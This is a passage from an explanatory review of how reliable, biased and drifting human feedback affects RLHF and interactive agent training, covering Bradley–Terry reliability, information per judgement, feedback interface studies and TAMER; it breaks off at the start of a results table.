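# Quality and Drift of Human Feedback When People Repeatedly Correct AI Systems

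## What a single human judgement can teach a machine

Human feedback is any human judgement or correction that developers use to teach or steer an AI system. For example, a chatbot user presses a thumbs-down button, a programmer rejects a change proposed by a coding assistant, or a paid worker reads two summaries of an article and picks the better one. Developers collect such judgements in large numbers because nobody knows how to express the helpfulness of an answer or the quality of a summary as a formula that a computer could optimise. The people developers pay or recruit to judge AI outputs are called annotators.

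The best-known way of learning from annotators is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a model to score outputs in a way that predicts human judgements, then train a second model to produce outputs that score highly. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as one stage among several, since developers also train models on example answers to imitate and on problems whose solutions a program can check. Human preference remains the main guide where no program can check the result, as with tone, style and much of what people mean by helpfulness.

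These methods treat human judgements as measurements, which can contain errors. An annotator may answer at random when tired, be consistently biased in one direction, change her standards over an afternoon, or change them because the AI system has changed. These four errors need different remedies but can look similar in the data. How much harm they do depends on how much information each judgement carries, which is less than one might expect.

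### The forms of feedback

The most common form of feedback in RLHF is the pairwise comparison, in which an annotator chooses the better of two outputs. In a rating, the annotator gives one output a number, say from 1 to 5. Approval is a rating with only two values, such as thumbs up or thumbs down, or accept or reject. In a correction, the person edits a faulty output into what it should have been. In a demonstration, the person does the whole task as an example for the model to imitate.

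*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) classifies these forms by, among other things, how many outputs the person judges at once and whether she only observes or takes part. Both matter for consistency. When an annotator rates a single output, she has to remember her own scale, so that a 4 on Friday means what a 4 meant on Monday. In a comparison she can judge the outputs against each other, but each answer conveys little information. Taking part conveys more but requires more effort, and the information also depends on when she steps in. If she corrects a finished output, the learner has both the faulty version and the repaired one, whereas if she interrupts, it can only estimate what would have happened otherwise.

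*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all these forms of feedback as choices from a set of options. In a comparison, the set is the two options on the screen. Someone who demonstrates a task chooses among everything she could have done. Switching a robot off is also a choice, since the person could have let it carry on, and the robot's software can infer that standing still was better than whatever it would have done next. The scheme's weakness is that when the options aren't displayed, the learner has to assume what they were. A user who accepts a draft without changes may have thought it better than any edit, or may have had no time to edit. If the learner assumes the wrong one, it draws the wrong lesson from an honest click.

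### From a click to a trained system

Suppose an annotator reads two answers, A and B, to a question about removing a wine stain, and clicks on A. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes the usual screens for recording such a choice. Some offer five options from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. An early one at Anthropic offered eight, with no option for a tie. Training commonly uses only which answer was preferred, not by how much. Meta used the strength of the preference for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3, when the gains had shrunk.

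*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) set out a standard way to store a person's choice. People compared short video clips of a learning program's behaviour, and each entry holds the two clips and a pair of weights. Choosing one clip gives it all the weight, "equally good" splits the weight in half, and "cannot compare" removes the entry. The entry does not record the annotator's reasons. Lambert points out that preferring one answer to another also doesn't mean the preferred answer is correct, because both may be wrong and the preferred one only less so.

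The entries then train the reward model, which gives a score to any output. In language applications it is usually a copy of a language model with a small added layer that produces a single number. To get from clicks to numbers, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The formula uses only the difference between them, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the result. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred climbs towards 100% as the gap widens. Chess ratings also use the gap between two players to predict how often the stronger one wins.

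The factor β represents the annotator's reliability. At β = 0, she chooses at random. When the answers' scores differ by one point, she picks the better answer 73% of the time at β = 1 and 88% at β = 2. At very large β, she almost always picks it. Most implementations set β to 1 for everybody. One reason is that doubling β and halving every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no number of choices alone can show whether the annotators were reliable and the answers close in quality, or the annotators careless and the answers far apart. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating β requires calibration items, whose true scores are already known. They also list how β varies with fatigue and question order as an open problem.

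β describes errors that grow rarer as the choice grows easier. People also make errors of another sort: they look away, or hit the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. Half of those random answers come out right by luck, so such a person tops out at 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices more probable. For each entry, the software computes the loss −log P(chosen answer preferred) and changes the model's parameters to reduce it. With β = 1, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap is one minus the probability the model gave the chosen answer. Clicks the model considered unlikely therefore have the most influence, including mistaken ones. If the model gave A a 90% chance, a click on A produces a gradient of size 0.1, while a mistaken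 click on B produces one of size 0.9 and moves the scores in the wrong direction.

In the last step, the developers take a fresh set of prompts. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point. Textbooks also write the strength of this penalty as β, but it has nothing to do with the annotator. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this step. No annotator needs to read the new answers, so whatever the reward model learned from the annotators, including their mistakes, shapes answers that none of them saw.

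Developers prefer judgements on the outputs of their current model or a closely related one, so they go back to the annotators with new outputs after each round. Lambert describes a typical contract for such data as six weeks of weekly batches. In that time the annotators can change, and the outputs they judge change too.

### The information in one answer

The information in an answer is measured in bits, where one bit is the amount needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. If the learner assigns equal probability to A and B being better, an annotator who is never wrong supplies exactly one bit by choosing between them, the maximum possible.

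A fallible one supplies less. *Monte Carlo Sort for unreliable human comparisons* (2016) models a human judgement as a noisy channel that transmits the right answer with probability p and the wrong one otherwise. Communication theory has long had the capacity of such a channel, and *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (2017) gives it in the usual form: one minus the entropy of the error. Since being right with probability p and being wrong with probability p leave the same uncertainty, the information in the answer is

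1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A binary judgement carries at most about 0.53 bits of information when the annotator is right 90% of the time, 0.19 bits at 75%, and only 0.05 bits at 63%. The information falls much more steeply than the accuracy. Even in principle, matching the information in one infallible answer takes more than five answers from an annotator who is right 75% of the time, and about twenty from one who is right 63% of the time.

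Occasional inattention also loses a lot of information, for the same reason. A person who answers at random a tenth of the time and perfectly otherwise is right 95% of the time, so the formula gives 0.71 bits per answer. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) explains that the learner cannot distinguish the random answers from the others, and that it would keep 0.9 bits if it could.

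These figures assume that the learner starts at fifty-fifty. If it already gives A a 90% chance of being the better answer, an infallible reply provides 0.47 bits and a reply from the 75% annotator provides 0.07. Developers therefore have reason to ask about pairs on which the reward model is undecided, but under Bradley–Terry the value of asking depends on why it is undecided. The question is a good one if the model has not been trained on similar pairs. If the two answers are about equally good, the annotator chooses almost at random and her reply provides almost no information.

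A judgement can carry more information when people have more options to choose from. A choice among m equally likely options can carry up to log₂ m bits, so a five-step scale could carry 2.3 bits and the selection of one behaviour out of a thousand nearly ten, which is why a demonstration can teach so much at once. To reach these limits, people have to use the extra options consistently, and experiments have found that they do not always do so. Adding a button for ties does not increase the information per judgement when the aim is to find out which of two models people prefer. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) treats discarding ties as the best case, on the ground that counting them can only lower the information per judgement.

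### Why asking again has a limit

Asking several annotators to judge the same pair strengthens a weak signal. If three annotators are each independently right with probability 0.75, all three are right with probability 0.75³, or 0.42, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, also 0.42. The majority is therefore right 84% of the time. With five annotators, it is right 90% of the time.

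The arithmetic assumes that the annotators err independently. If the same thing misleads all three, such as a confident tone in the wrong answer, they err on the same pairs, and the majority is right 75% of the time, the same as each annotator alone.

Ratings show the limit more exactly. Let each rating be the true value plus two errors: one that is drawn afresh each time, with a typical size (standard deviation) of σ, and one that all the ratings have in common, with a typical size of τ. Averaging n ratings divides the variance of the first error by n. It does nothing to the second, because every rating contains the same amount of it. The mean then has a typical error of

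√(σ²/n + τ²)

For example, on a 100-point scale with an individual error of σ = 20 and a common error of τ = 5, the common error is a quarter the size of the individual error and easy to overlook.

| Ratings averaged | Independent part | Common part | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 20.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 11.2 |
| 16 | 5 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 25 | 4 | 5 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 2 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 400 | 1 | 5 | 5.1 |

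The first sixteen ratings cut the error by almost two thirds. The next 384 cut it by two more points, and no number of ratings brings it below 5. After the first sixteen, a developer gains more by looking for the source of the error they share than by paying for more ratings.

Which errors a set of ratings shares depends on who gave the ratings. One annotator's severity affects all her ratings, so averaging 25 of them does not remove it. Averaging ratings from 25 annotators largely cancels severity and leniency, but it does not remove errors caused by the wording of the instructions or the layout of the screen, which are the same for everyone. Counting judgements can mislead in a similar way. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and nine answers yield 36 pairs. Those pairs all come from one ranking for one prompt, and Lambert reports that mixing them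 into the data as if they were separate items made the reward model overfit.

An error that annotators share also survives the usual check on averaged labels. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of texts labelled for emotion in 28 languages, describes this check, which splits the annotations at random into two halves, derives labels from each half, and counts how often the labels match. This measure of reliability tends to rise with the number of annotations. But both halves contain the shared error in full, so their labels can match almost perfectly and still be wrong.

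### Noise, bias and drift

A cook scores the saltiness of soups from 0 to 100. She tastes three spoonfuls from a pot whose correct score is 50 and gives them 46, 55 and 49. This scatter is noise, random variation that averages out over many independent judgements. Her colleague, who grew up on salty food, gives the same pot 42 on average. He has a bias, an error in one direction that remains however many of his scores one averages. By ten in the evening the first cook's palate has dulled, and she gives about 42 to the same pot she scored at about 50 at six o'clock. This is drift, a systematic change over time in how a person judges the same thing. To find out how consistent she is, someone can give her another spoonful from a pot she has already scored, without telling her it is the same pot. Her test–retest reliability is how closely the second score matches the first.

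A cook tastes soups made by her apprentice, who salts each new one according to her last remark. She finds a soup bland, he adds salt, she grows used to more salt, and the next soup tastes bland as well. By following her feedback, the apprentice has changed her standard. A system that learns from human feedback can change the standards of the people who correct it in the same way.

Most datasets contain one judgement per item, like an evening when the cook tastes each soup once. Suppose the scores average 50 in the first hour and 42 in the last. The later soups may have had less salt, her palate may have dulled, or the colleague may have taken over the tasting. If there were only a few soups, the drop may be due to chance. The record contains only the scores, each of which is the sum of a true value, a bias, the drift up to that hour and some noise. Tasting more soups does not help separate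 them, because each new soup adds another unknown true value along with its one score.

Tasting the same pots a second time helps, because each pot's true value stays the same and subtracting the first score from the second removes it. The average difference over many pots estimates the drift between the tastings, and the spread of the differences gives the noise. If each score has an error of 20 points, the differences scatter by about 28, or √2 times as much. The subtraction also removes bias, so a person can have perfect test–retest reliability and be wrong every time. To catch bias, someone has to slip in a soup of known saltiness. Separating ordinary fatigue from the apprentice's influence means holding the recipe fixed and checking whether the taster's scores still move. If every second score is exactly eight points lower than the first, the correlation between the two sets is a perfect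 1, and anyone who reports only the correlation will miss the drift.

Researchers far more often compare one annotator with another, but agreement between people doesn't measure how consistent each person is. Suppose two annotators share the same taste and each is right 75% of the time, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases. Now suppose two other annotators are perfectly consistent but have different tastes, which conflict on 37.5% of the pairs. They also agree 62.5% of the time. These situations can't be told apart from one answer per person, although the first calls for more answers per pair and the second for a decision about whose taste the system should follow. Asking each annotator again would distinguish them, because the first two would agree with themselves 62.5% of the time, if they had forgotten their earlier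 answers, and the other two always would. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) uses the same reasoning when it remarks that some of the disagreement between annotators would remain even if they were the same person.

Researchers rarely ask an annotator to judge the same item twice. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a 2025 count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported test–retest reliability. One reason is cost, since the money spent on repeating an item could have paid for a new one. Repetition can also distort the consistency it is meant to measure. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) lists carelessness, distraction and a relaxing of standards in tired annotators among the side effects. The interval between the two judgements matters too. After ten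 minutes, the annotator may remember her first answer and so look more consistent than she is. After a month, she has probably forgotten it, but any drift in her judgement over that month will also affect the difference between her answers.

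## How the kind of question and the screen change the answer

A judgement's reliability depends on the question as well as the person. Someone who can easily tell which of two routes is better for a robot may steer badly when she has to demonstrate the route herself. Her choice between the two may also change if the screen shows a score beside each.

### Four ways to correct a description

Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, had 149 people check descriptions of short video clips. One description was "Person carries bags of books up the stairs", for a clip in which the person was carrying paper towels. The team, mostly at the University of Florida, assigned each participant to one of four input methods for the whole session:

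- In the yes/no method, she said whether the description was correct.
- In error selection, she clicked on the wrong words, here "bags of books".
- In error correction, she also typed the right ones.
- In free text, she could rewrite the sentence as she liked and add details.

The participants had a median age of 20 and took part for extra credit. Each had 30 minutes to review up to 100 clips. Half of the descriptions were correct, a quarter contained one error, 15% contained two and 10% were wrong throughout. The researchers excluded 13 people whose average score fell below 60%, which left 31 in the error-selection group and 35 in each of the other groups. The descriptions came from an existing dataset and did not improve in response to the corrections, so any change over the session came from the participants.

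Yes/no answers were the fastest after Shahriari and colleagues adjusted the times for the length of the clip and of the description. Selecting words took 1.5 standard deviations longer than answering yes or no, and the two methods that required typing, correcting words and writing free text, took more than 4.5 standard deviations longer. The two typing methods did not differ significantly from each other.

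The researchers divided the clips into four blocks of 25 to track changes over the session. People sped up with every method, mostly between the first block and the second. Average quality held steady for three blocks, then dropped by about 1.1 standard deviations in the fourth. The drop was steepest for free text, which had scored highest in the first three blocks. By the fourth, its quality had fallen two standard deviations below its starting level and was lower than that of both error selection and error correction. Free text had also become faster than error correction by then.

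Getting faster without a drop in quality suggests practice. At the end, the free-text writers got faster but their feedback got worse, which suggests less effort, and the researchers suspect fatigue and boredom. People who selected or corrected words changed less, perhaps because the task led them through the sentence word by word and gave them fewer ways to take shortcuts.

The scoring makes these results harder to interpret. The researchers split each description into components, such as the person, the action, the object and the place. They gave a point for each component the participant rightly kept, corrected or removed, then divided the total by the number of components. Participants who typed could score above 1 by adding correct details, whereas a yes/no answer scored either 1 or 0. The researchers therefore put more weight on changes over time than on differences between methods.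 Even those changes are ambiguous, because the score of a participant who types can fall if she no longer bothers to add details or if she misses more errors, which would worry a developer much more.

### Which corrections taught the models most

The same team used the feedback to train two models that take video and text as input, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Video-LLaVA. Each model received a clip, its description and a participant's feedback, and predicted whether the information was accurate. The researchers used 80 clips for training, 10 for tuning and 10 for testing. They also tried using a language model, Llama 3, to turn the three simpler kinds of feedback into full sentences like those the free-text participants wrote.

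| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | After rewriting | Video-LLaVA | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – | 40% | – |
| Yes/no | 80% | 78% | 65% | 26% |
| Error selection | 80% | 76% | 57% | 39% |
| Error correction | 84% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
| Free text | 90% | – | 75% | – |

Free text produced the most accurate models when feedback was used in its original form, followed by error correction. Yes/no answers did at least as well as error selection and took less time. One reason the researchers give is that people who agree a sentence is wrong can still disagree about which words are wrong.

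Rewriting helped when the participant had supplied the correct words. When the participant had only answered "no", there was no correction to rewrite, so Llama 3 had to guess what was wrong with the description, and its guesses were often plausible but false. For Video-LLaVA, this cut accuracy from 65% to 26%, which was worse than training without any feedback.

These figures are weak evidence for choosing a method. With ten test clips, one unusual clip can shift a result by several points. The models also saw the participant's feedback along with the description, so in the yes/no condition a model could do well by repeating her verdict, without learning much about video. The comparison also holds the number of clips fixed, whereas developers are usually limited by how many hours people can spend giving feedback. Someone answering yes or no could review many more clips in an hour than someone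 writing sentences, and Shahriari and colleagues suggest that a large volume of reliable yes/no answers may be more useful than a smaller set of uneven explanations.

### Choosing the next question

The best question to ask also depends on what the learner already knows. Expected information gain is a standard way to take this into account. The learner keeps a list of aims the person might have, with a probability for each. For every question it could ask, it considers each possible answer, works out how the probabilities would change, and measures how much uncertainty would remain. It then asks the question that promises the largest average reduction. The same quantity has a shorter form:

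expected gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the aim)

H is the entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. The first term measures how uncertain the learner is about the person's answer. The second measures the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew what the person wanted, because people answer partly at random.

For example, a robot has to cross a room, and its owner has one of four equally likely aims: to spare the rug, save time, avoid the cat or keep close to the wall. Each aim has its own best path. If the owner makes no mistakes and demonstrates the path she wants, the robot learns which of the four aims she has, a gain of two bits. If the robot instead asks her to choose between the path that spares the rug and the quickest one, her answer is informative only when she has one of those two aims. If she has either of the other two, she chooses at random, so the expected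 gain is half a bit.

Jeon and colleagues propose using this measure to choose between kinds of feedback as well as between individual questions, and note that a developer can also include the cost of the person's time. They tested the idea on eight simulated maps of 25 by 25 squares, where a path's value depended on the colours of the squares it crossed. They used four maps for the learner's questions and the other four to test it. A program that knew the true values stood in for the human. Because the program always answered correctly, the learner could discard every candidate that an answer contradicted, and it chose the question expected to leave the fewest candidates.

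In ten-round runs averaged over 50 sets of true values, the learner learned a lot from early demonstrations but little from later ones. Comparisons narrowed the candidates further but took more questions. When the learner could choose between the two, it did best by asking for demonstrations early and comparisons later. This produced better routes than demonstrations alone and took fewer questions than comparisons alone.

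Learning from demonstrations levels off because a demonstration shows only which path is best. Once all the remaining candidates agree on the best path between the points the learner can ask about, another demonstration adds no information, even though the candidates may still disagree on a new map. A comparison can still distinguish between them by presenting two mediocre paths that they rank differently.

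### When the learner misjudges the person

This order of questions suits a person who demonstrates without error. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues examined what happens when the person is less reliable than the learner assumes (*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, 2022). They represent reliability by β, the same factor as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and apply it to demonstrations and emergency stops as well as comparisons.

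In their simulations, demonstrations taught the learner more when the person was reliable, and comparisons taught it more when she was not, even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback. Suppose the robot's owner can take twenty paths across the room. Four are each worth one point under a different one of her possible aims and nothing under the others, and the other sixteen are worth nothing under any aim. At β = 5, a demonstration gives 1.65 bits and the best comparison gives 0.47. At β = 1, a demonstration gives 0.04 bits and the best comparison gives 0.08. At β = 1 she takes one of the sixteen useless paths about three times in four, and the robot learns nothing from those demonstrations, whereas a comparison can leave those paths out.

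Ghosal and colleagues also found that assuming too much reliability does more harm than assuming too little. Suppose a person mistakenly picks an option worth one point less than the best one. If the learner assumes low reliability (β = 1), it calculates that someone with her true aim would make that choice at most 37% of the time. At β = 5 the limit is 0.7%, so the learner treats one slip as strong evidence that she wants something else. Assuming too little reliability is safer. If she never errs, her true aim remains among the best explanations of her answers at any assumed β, and a low β only makes the learner take longer to become confident. The researchers advise developers who cannot estimate β well to guess low.

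A developer can estimate β by telling people what to aim for and measuring how far their answers fall short. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with simulated people, collecting five answers for each of four known aims. A learner using the estimated β did almost as well as one given the true β, and much better than one that assumed β = 1 when the simulated people were far less reliable than that.

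Estimating β helps less with bias. The researchers simulated people who were short-sighted, who attended mainly to the most intense moment of a path, or who were too optimistic about what would happen next. With demonstrations, fitting β improved learning from the first two groups but not from the optimists, and a learner given the exact bias often did much better still. Because β can represent a bias only as extra noise, the learner gives biased answers less weight but doesn't correct for the direction of their errors.

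A wrong β can also lead the learner to choose the wrong questions. In one simulation, comparisons were highly reliable and demonstrations were almost random. A learner that assumed the same middling reliability for both underestimated how much more it could learn from comparisons. Choosing questions with the right β made a large difference in that case.

The study also included seven real users. Each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five aims, using deliberately slippery controls that made demonstrating hard. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations, and it helped especially when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. It made little difference for comparisons, which the users answered almost perfectly. Results from seven people on one simple task can't establish how reliable people are in general, but they show that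 starting with demonstrations is a poor rule when demonstrating is difficult.

All of these calculations use one fixed β per person for each kind of question. But the free-text writers in the video study changed within half an hour, so a β estimated at the start of their session would have been too high by the end, and overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

### Six kinds of feedback, all simulated

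Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared more kinds of feedback on harder tasks. Their ten environments included six simulated bodies learning to move, a robot arm and three driving tasks. They tested six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. A description assigns a value to a whole class of situations, for example by rating how good it is to be close behind another car at high speed.

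No human took part. A program computed the ratings, comparisons and descriptions from the true reward, and took the demonstrations and corrections from expert models the researchers had already trained. For each form of feedback in each environment, the researchers collected 10,000 items, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train an agent. They repeated this five times with fresh datasets.

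Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally gave the best results, though demonstrations worked better on one task, which involved a swimming body. Other forms of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons in every environment. Some of the agents performed as well as the expert in three environments, but in others, including the swimming task, all of them fell well short of an agent trained on the true reward.

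The researchers then added random errors of comparable size to each form of feedback. In the two environments they show in detail, this noise harmed ratings and comparisons most, moving the reward models trained on them further from the true reward. It affected descriptions less. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final agent, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise mostly flips judgements between nearly equal options, which makes the reward model rely more on the clearer differences.

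A reward model that closely matched the true reward did not always produce a good agent. On a simulated four-legged body, agents performed disappointingly despite a close match. On a simulated human body, agents came close to expert performance even though their reward models matched the true reward less well than on the other bodies. So agreement with held-out judgements, the easiest thing for a developer to check, is an uncertain guide to how the trained system will behave.

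Averaging the six reward models, one for each form of feedback, matched the best single form on a running task but did no better than the typical single form on a walking task. The errors of different forms evidently do not always cancel out.

The success of descriptions is little evidence of what people could provide. The program produced them by grouping thousands of moments from the training runs and averaging the true reward in each group, which is much harder for a person than choosing between two clips. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such feedback from people would be difficult. They also add noise of the same relative strength to every form, although people find some forms harder than others, and the noise does not grow as a session goes on. The study shows how useful each form could be if people answered all of them about equally well. Experiments with real annotators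 are needed to test whether they do.

### Changing the screen but not the task

Suppose a vehicle on a map loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gets 50 points for reaching a goal five moves away. Route A takes it three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins. Route B takes it three moves towards the goal and picks up none. A has scored −1 so far and B −3, but B can still finish with 45 points and A with at most 41.

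A person who adds up the points so far will prefer A, while one who asks which vehicle made better decisions will prefer B. Most learning software is based on the assumption that people add up the points, which is called partial return. If someone prefers B for its good decisions, the software wrongly infers that she dislikes coins, because the routes have the same number of moves and differ only in the coins. The main alternative is to assume that people judge by regret, which is how far a route falls short of the best possible play.

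Researchers usually respond to this problem by looking for a better model of how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead tried to get people to choose the way the model assumes. In each experiment, they taught participants the scoring rules of a delivery game like the one above, then showed them pairs of routes and asked which was better. Since everyone had learned the same rules, the researchers could check whether the learning algorithm recovered them from the answers.

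In the first experiment, the screen displayed each route's partial return to 39 people and its regret to 43 others, while 42 more saw only the routes. Each person judged between 35 and 50 pairs. Nobody told the first two groups to use the numbers, but each group's choices fitted the quantity it saw significantly better than the choices of people who saw no numbers. Reward functions learned from those choices also led to near-optimal driving more often, at almost every dataset size. The researchers present this experiment as a proof of concept because computing the numbers requires the scoring rules that the learner is supposed to discover.

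The second experiment replaced the numbers with training. Ten people learned to calculate partial return, ten learned to calculate regret and ten learned neither, and each judged the same 50 pairs. Both kinds of training made people's choices fit the corresponding model significantly better. Training in regret also improved the reward functions that the software learned, but training in partial return did not, and those reward functions were comparatively poor even though the choices fit the partial return model well.

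Training also takes effort, and people may not carry it over to another task. The researchers taught people to calculate either partial return or regret in the delivery game, then tested them in a different game with a spaceship. Those who had learned partial return still applied it, but training in regret had no significant effect. The regret group also reported more difficulty concentrating and following the method. The researchers suspect that learning a harder calculation and then a second game had tired them out.

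Rewording the question takes the least effort. The researchers replaced the standard question, "Which path do you prefer?", with questions designed to encourage a particular way of judging. Answers moved towards the intended model, but the shift was significant only for certain models in certain settings.

The regret calculation also assumes that the vehicle drives well from then on, and B is the better route only if it does. A viewer who expects the vehicle to get lost before reaching the goal may reasonably prefer the two coins that A already has. Anything on the screen or in the instructions that makes the vehicle seem more or less capable can therefore change her answer, even though she values coins and goals the same as before. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to an alternative model by Marklund and Van Roy (2024) that doesn't assume the vehicle will drive perfectly afterwards.

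People's answers also depend on what they think the answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues from 2024 and 2025, in which people often changed their judgements when they believed these would train a learning system. Some overrode their own opinion to teach the system a norm they thought it should follow. Telling annotators what their work is for may therefore change their answers.

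Most of the differences between partial return and regret disappear when annotators judge one chatbot answer at a time, because there are no later moves to consider. These differences would matter for language models that carry out long tasks in many steps.

### Splitting long answers into claims

An annotator who compares two long chatbot answers has to remember the first while reading the second, and may skip parts of both. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a screen that divides each answer into short claims, each containing one piece of information. Claims that seem less relevant to the user's question appear fainter. Lines connect similar claims in the two answers and are labeled with a keyword for what the claims share. Pointing at a claim highlights the similar claims in the other answer.

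The researchers first tested the idea on simulated annotators, who benefited mainly when they were uncertain. In an online study, they then compared the choices of 160 people with those recorded in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between chatbot answers. The new screen raised agreement with the recorded choices by 4.7% on average, and by 6.4% when people were unsure. It also added 18 seconds to each judgement. In a further test with 36 people, ranking claims by relevance helped them focus on important information, and linking similar claims made the claims less work to compare.

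If accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, each answer provides about 80% more information, so spending an extra 18 seconds is worthwhile when an ordinary comparison takes longer than about 23 seconds. That is likely for two long texts and unlikely for two short ones. This calculation assumes the recorded choices are correct, but they are also human judgements. If earlier annotators shared a bias, better agreement with them may partly reproduce it.

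Shi and colleagues say that the screen is unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence. These are qualities of the whole text, and a list of claims leaves out much of what an annotator needs to judge them. A developer who used the screen for every question would get more careful judgements about content but could lose information about how the AI's answer reads.

Other designers have changed how many outputs people compare at once. Shi and colleagues describe Interactive-RLHF, an interface that lets people compare whole groups of an agent's behaviours. They say it makes alignment more efficient, but note that most work of this kind concerns reinforcement-learning agents rather than language models.

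### Steering people or measuring them

A person who sees a regret score beside each route and prefers the route with the lower score may just be comparing the numbers. If developers adjust a screen until people's answers fit a model, the fit is no longer evidence that the model describes those people. The screen may have replaced errors that differed between annotators with one that they all share. The data would then look cleaner, but averaging can't remove a shared error.

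Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change how people turn what they want into a choice between two routes, not what people want. Everyone in the delivery game had learned the same scoring rules, and the researchers used those rules to judge whether the software had learned the right thing. On that test, showing people either quantity helped, as did training them in regret.

They also argue that no screen is neutral, because developers have to word the question somehow and decide what to display, and either decision can affect the answers. A developer who gives no thought to the screen still influences the answers, without knowing in which direction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see annotators' judgements as more like survey responses than readings of a stable preference, a view also found in several recent studies.

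The second argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that a particular influence is harmless. The first argument depends on knowing what people want, and the researchers knew this only because they had taught it. The people trained in partial return fitted the model better, but the software still learned poor reward functions from them. A developer without the scoring rules would have seen only the improved fit and might have considered the training a success.

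Outside such games, nobody teaches annotators how much to value brevity or warmth in an answer. They may form a preference only when asked for one, based on whatever the question makes them notice. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. Changing the screen could then change the preference itself, which would make it hard to separate what people want from how they express it.

DxHF is easier to defend on this point, although it also directs attention by making some claims fainter. The annotators who made the recorded choices had compared ordinary blocks of text, so DxHF moved people towards judgements that others had reached without it. Developers could apply a similar test to a screen that displays numbers or one that people use after special training. They would train a system on the answers people give using that screen, then ask people who have never used the screen whether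 they prefer the result.

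## Trainers who reward and punish a learning agent step by step

The people in those experiments mostly judged outputs that their answers did not change. Someone who trains an agent live, by contrast, watches a robot or a game character act and presses a button for good or bad. The behaviour changes within seconds, so she next judges something that her own feedback has already altered.

The simplest approach is to treat each press as a reward and let a reinforcement-learning program collect as many rewards as it can, but this often fails. If a trainer rewards a robot dog for every step towards its basket and gives nothing for a step back, the dog can earn the most by walking back and forth forever. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) cite earlier studies that found such loops and argue that a press is better understood as a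 comment on the agent's behaviour.

### TAMER

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER in 2008. The name stands for "training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement". TAMER avoids the loop because it never adds up feedback over time. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, write it in two lines:

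Ĥ = the function that minimises Σ [Ĥ(s, a) − H(s, a)]²

next action = the a with the highest Ĥ(s, a)

H(s, a) is the feedback the trainer gave for action a in situation s, and Ĥ is the learner's prediction of it. The first line fits the predictions to all the feedback so far. If the learner stores a separate number for each action in each situation, the best fit is the average of the feedback that action received there. The second line picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. The learner doesn't plan ahead because the method assumes the trainer has already taken the consequences into account.

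TAMER also assumes that the trainer has an ideal way of doing the task in mind and scores each action against it, so the same action in the same situation gets the same score in the tenth minute as in the first. This feedback is policy-independent because it doesn't depend on the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. Feedback that also depends on how well the agent currently behaves is policy-dependent.

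Researchers had already noticed that trainers gave less feedback as a session went on, possibly because the agent had improved or because the trainers were tired.

### The virtual dog

To distinguish between these explanations, MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After every step, the trainer moved a slider that ran from −50 to 50. Its labels included scolding and a mild electric shock on one side, praise and treats on the other, and "Do Nothing" at zero.

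The researchers had programmed the dog's behavior in advance, so the feedback did not affect it. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted path. The researchers showed the trainers examples of all three and told each trainer which kind she had. She then watched three runs. The dog was always "alright" in the third run, but its behavior in the first two depended on the trainer's group. The researchers compared the groups' feedback on the first step of the third run, which was the same step for everyone.

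| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
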